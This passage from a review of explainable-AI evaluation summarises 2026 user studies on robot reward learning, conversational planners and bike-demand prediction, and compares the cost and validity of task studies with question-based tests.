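The four features φ describe the arm's distance from the laptop, from people and from the table, and how upright the mug is. The robot has to work out the weights θ. If the mug passes the laptop at a different distance in every demonstration, the robot can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the mug upright. The method therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for a demonstration focused on it.

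Twelve people taught the real arm in three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed the path it would take. In the third, the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. Everybody knew all four aims from the start. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features in every condition, which made 216 in total.

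The researchers retrained the robot on the new demonstrations together with a fixed earlier set, then scored the paths it would choose. On their scale, the worst and best available paths are 1 point apart.

| | No guidance | Robot shows its path | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the robot's score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload reported by participants (0–100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
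| Participants who preferred this condition | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and its advantage over each of the other conditions was significant (p < 0.001). The improvement was small, at about 2% of the range.

The improvement also depended on a change in how the robot learned. After naming a feature, the robot used the new demonstrations mainly to learn about that feature, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. When Merker and colleagues retrained the robot on the same demonstrations without this weighting, its score changed by −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise people may have concentrated on anything. Much of the benefit may therefore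 have come from using information about what people were concentrating on, rather than from better teaching.

The explanation changed what people did. Most said they had emphasised the feature named in the explanation, whereas people who had only seen the robot's path often picked the wrong one. But when participants were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and went closer than before. Both groups would have correctly answered the question "Which feature does the robot misunderstand?", but they taught the robot opposite lessons about that distance.

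People's ratings did not match the results. Workload did not differ significantly between conditions, and equal numbers of people preferred seeing the path and seeing the explanation. One person who preferred the path said that seeing it made the flaws easier to identify and correct, but on average the demonstrations in the path condition left the robot slightly worse than before.

### An explanation before each set of questions

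Guiding a robot arm by hand is hard work. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot show people two paths at a time and ask which they preferred. The robot learned the reward from their choices, so the researchers scored what the robot had learned.

The researchers independently varied the explanation and the robot's starting beliefs. The explanation named the feature the robot was uncertain about and included a request to focus on it. With the improved starting beliefs, the robot kept what it had learned from earlier demonstrations about well-covered features, discarded what it believed about the poorly covered one, and assumed that irrelevant objects such as an apple didn't matter. This directed its questions towards the feature it had learned least about. The researchers didn't have to tell participants about this change.

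Another 12 people tried all four combinations on simulated paths. With each combination, they answered ten questions for each of two features. The table shows each version's advantage in learned reward over the plain version, in standard deviations of the within-participant differences.

| Version | Advantage in learned reward | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
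| Better starting beliefs | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanation and the better starting beliefs each helped on their own, by about the same amount (p = 0.98), and helped most when combined. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the gain from introducing both.

When the robot gave an explanation, people found its questions significantly easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported less workload. Better starting beliefs improved the learned reward about as much as the explanation did, but had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The explanation didn't significantly change whether people felt that the questions covered what mattered, and the preference ranking showed no significant differences either. Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature, and one of them preferred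 to balance the features personally.

The researchers' simulations supported that participant's point. When one feature was poorly covered, simulated people who attended only to that feature taught the robot quickly at first, but after more questions the learned reward got worse. Their answers contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. Real people probably don't ignore the other features so completely, but the study with participants stopped after ten questions per feature, so it can't show whether the explanation would keep helping.

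In both studies, the robot explains what it doesn't know about its reward rather than why it took an action. The explanation also gives people the answer to the obvious test question, which would be leakage in a test of understanding but is what someone who has to correct the robot needs.

### Talking to a planner

Two other 2026 studies tested explanations that people can get by chatting with a language model. Neither involved an RL agent, but both measured how well people did on a task.

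In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's day. They had 15 minutes to choose from 19 activities, such as Bob's piano lesson or a drink with friends, each worth between 1 and 3 points. The activities didn't all fit into the day, and the best possible plan was worth 27 points. A planning program could work out which activities conflicted, but it didn't have their point values, so people had to decide for themselves what to give up.

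All participants could ask why an activity was missing from the plan, whether it could be added, how to add it and what would happen if they insisted on it. One group, of 65, chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from templates. The other group, of 66, typed questions to a language model or clicked on its suggestions. The same program worked out the conflicts for both groups.

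The chat group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5. Ten people in the chat group and nine in the template group found the best plan. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores, calculated from their reported spread, runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so chat may have slightly raised or lowered scores. The chat group gave significantly higher ratings on both questions about how helpful the explanations were, even though the scores don't show which interface worked better.

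Fouilhé and colleagues also found that chat users who asked more questions scored more points (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. They take this as a sign that engaging with the chat helps people. An equally possible explanation is that keen or able participants both ask more questions and plan better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to ask few or many questions.

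The study had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had already found explanations of this kind more effective than none. It therefore tests how the answers were presented, not their content. For RL, it suggests that a more pleasant way of asking questions may raise ratings without measurably affecting results. Explanations of an RL agent may not work as well as the planner's, because the planner calculates its conflicts exactly, whereas an explanation of a neural network may be false.

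### Better predictions and modest understanding

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, measured understanding and performance in the same people. Their 42 participants predicted how many bikes a rental service would rent out in an hour, with help from a program that was often wrong. The researchers had deliberately trained the program on too little data, and it had learned, for example, that demand rises in strong wind.

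In the learning phase, participants saw 16 cases with the program's prediction and charts of how each factor contributed to it. They made their own prediction and then found out the true number. One group could ask a language model about the charts, and the other could read a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants then predicted new cases without this help or any feedback. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the program works and eight about where it makes large errors.

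| | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the program works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |
| Average prediction error, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (program alone) |

Participants beat the program clearly, with an average error of 99.31 bikes, about 18% lower. Their answers were less impressive. Some correct answers must have been guesses, and a simple formula removes them if people either know an answer or choose at random:

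share known = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

Across both groups, participants correctly answered about 48% of the questions about how the program works. After correcting for guessing, they knew (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 35% of the answers. They correctly answered 33% of the questions about the program's errors, or about 19% after the same correction, (0.33 − 0.17) / 0.83. Participants could still correct the program's predictions even though they could identify few of its weak spots.

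They may not have needed to understand it. Anyone who knows that few people cycle in strong wind will lower a prediction that looks too high, and the feedback on 16 cases showed them how far off the program tended to be. Kruschel and colleagues say that the better predictions are not direct evidence of comprehension. Everybody saw the charts and had some form of assistance, so we can't tell from the study how much either contributed.

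The study by Kruschel and colleagues shows that people can perform well with modest understanding, but it leaves open whether better understanding would have helped them. The chat group did slightly better on both sets of questions and slightly worse at predicting. None of these differences was significant, but with about 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A more direct test would be to check whether people who answered more questions correctly also made smaller prediction errors. Kruschel and colleagues have the data for this but don't report the correlation.

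The same could happen with an RL agent. A dispatcher may learn from experience to overrule the delivery robot on rainy days without knowing that it does badly then because an umbrella stand drips on its route. If somebody moved the stand, the dispatcher would keep overruling the robot unnecessarily, while a dispatcher who knew the cause would stop.

### What a task study costs

Participants in Kruschel and colleagues' study spent an average of 74 minutes each, or 52 hours in total, to compare only two kinds of assistance on one task. With a physical robot, an experimenter also has to be present for every demonstration.

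Results from one task may not apply to another. Fouilhé and colleagues used a single planning problem of moderate difficulty, and Merker and colleagues used the same few objects on a table throughout. A question test can cover more situations, because researchers can show a participant twenty different corridors in the time it takes to complete one delivery.

The person's skill also affects the result, often more than the explanation does. In the family-planning study, scores typically varied by more than 4 points between people in the same group, while the two groups differed by 0.3. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

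n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Researchers would need about 300 people per group (16 × 4.35²) to detect a one-point advantage with a standard deviation of 4.35. They need far fewer if everyone tries every version, as in Merker and colleagues' studies, but then people may carry over what they learned from one version to the next.

Skilled people may also have less to gain. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested text and audio explanations from an RL agent with experienced gamers. Those who received explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for those who didn't (p = 0.14). Their scores rose faster from session to session, by 9.3 points compared with 4.6 (p = 0.09). Neither difference was significant. If both are real, the explanations hurt performance at first and began to help later, and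 a study with only one session would have missed the benefit. Beginners, or experts in a game they had never seen, might have shown a different pattern.

### Questions as a first screen

Because task studies take longer, it makes sense to use question sets to decide which explanations to test in one. Suppose a laboratory has eight ways to explain the delivery robot. A question test with 30 people per method, at 15 minutes each, takes 60 hours of participants' time. A task study with the same number of people, at 75 minutes each, takes 300 hours. If the researchers test all eight methods with questions and run the task study only for the best two, they need 60 + 75 = 135 hours.

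The screen saves time only if it keeps the right methods, which depends on the questions. If the explanation is for someone who has to correct the robot, the researchers should ask what the robot has misunderstood. For a dispatcher who decides when to rely on the robot, they should ask in which corridors it will choose badly, much as Kruschel and colleagues asked where their program goes wrong. Testing whether people can predict the robot's next step could favour a method that helps with neither task.

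A method can also fail the screen and still be useful. The chess hints were useful, but they would have failed a screen with questions about how the assistant chose its moves. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by occasionally including a low-scoring method in the task study. They should also ask the participants in that study the same questions, to check whether those who answered well made better decisions.
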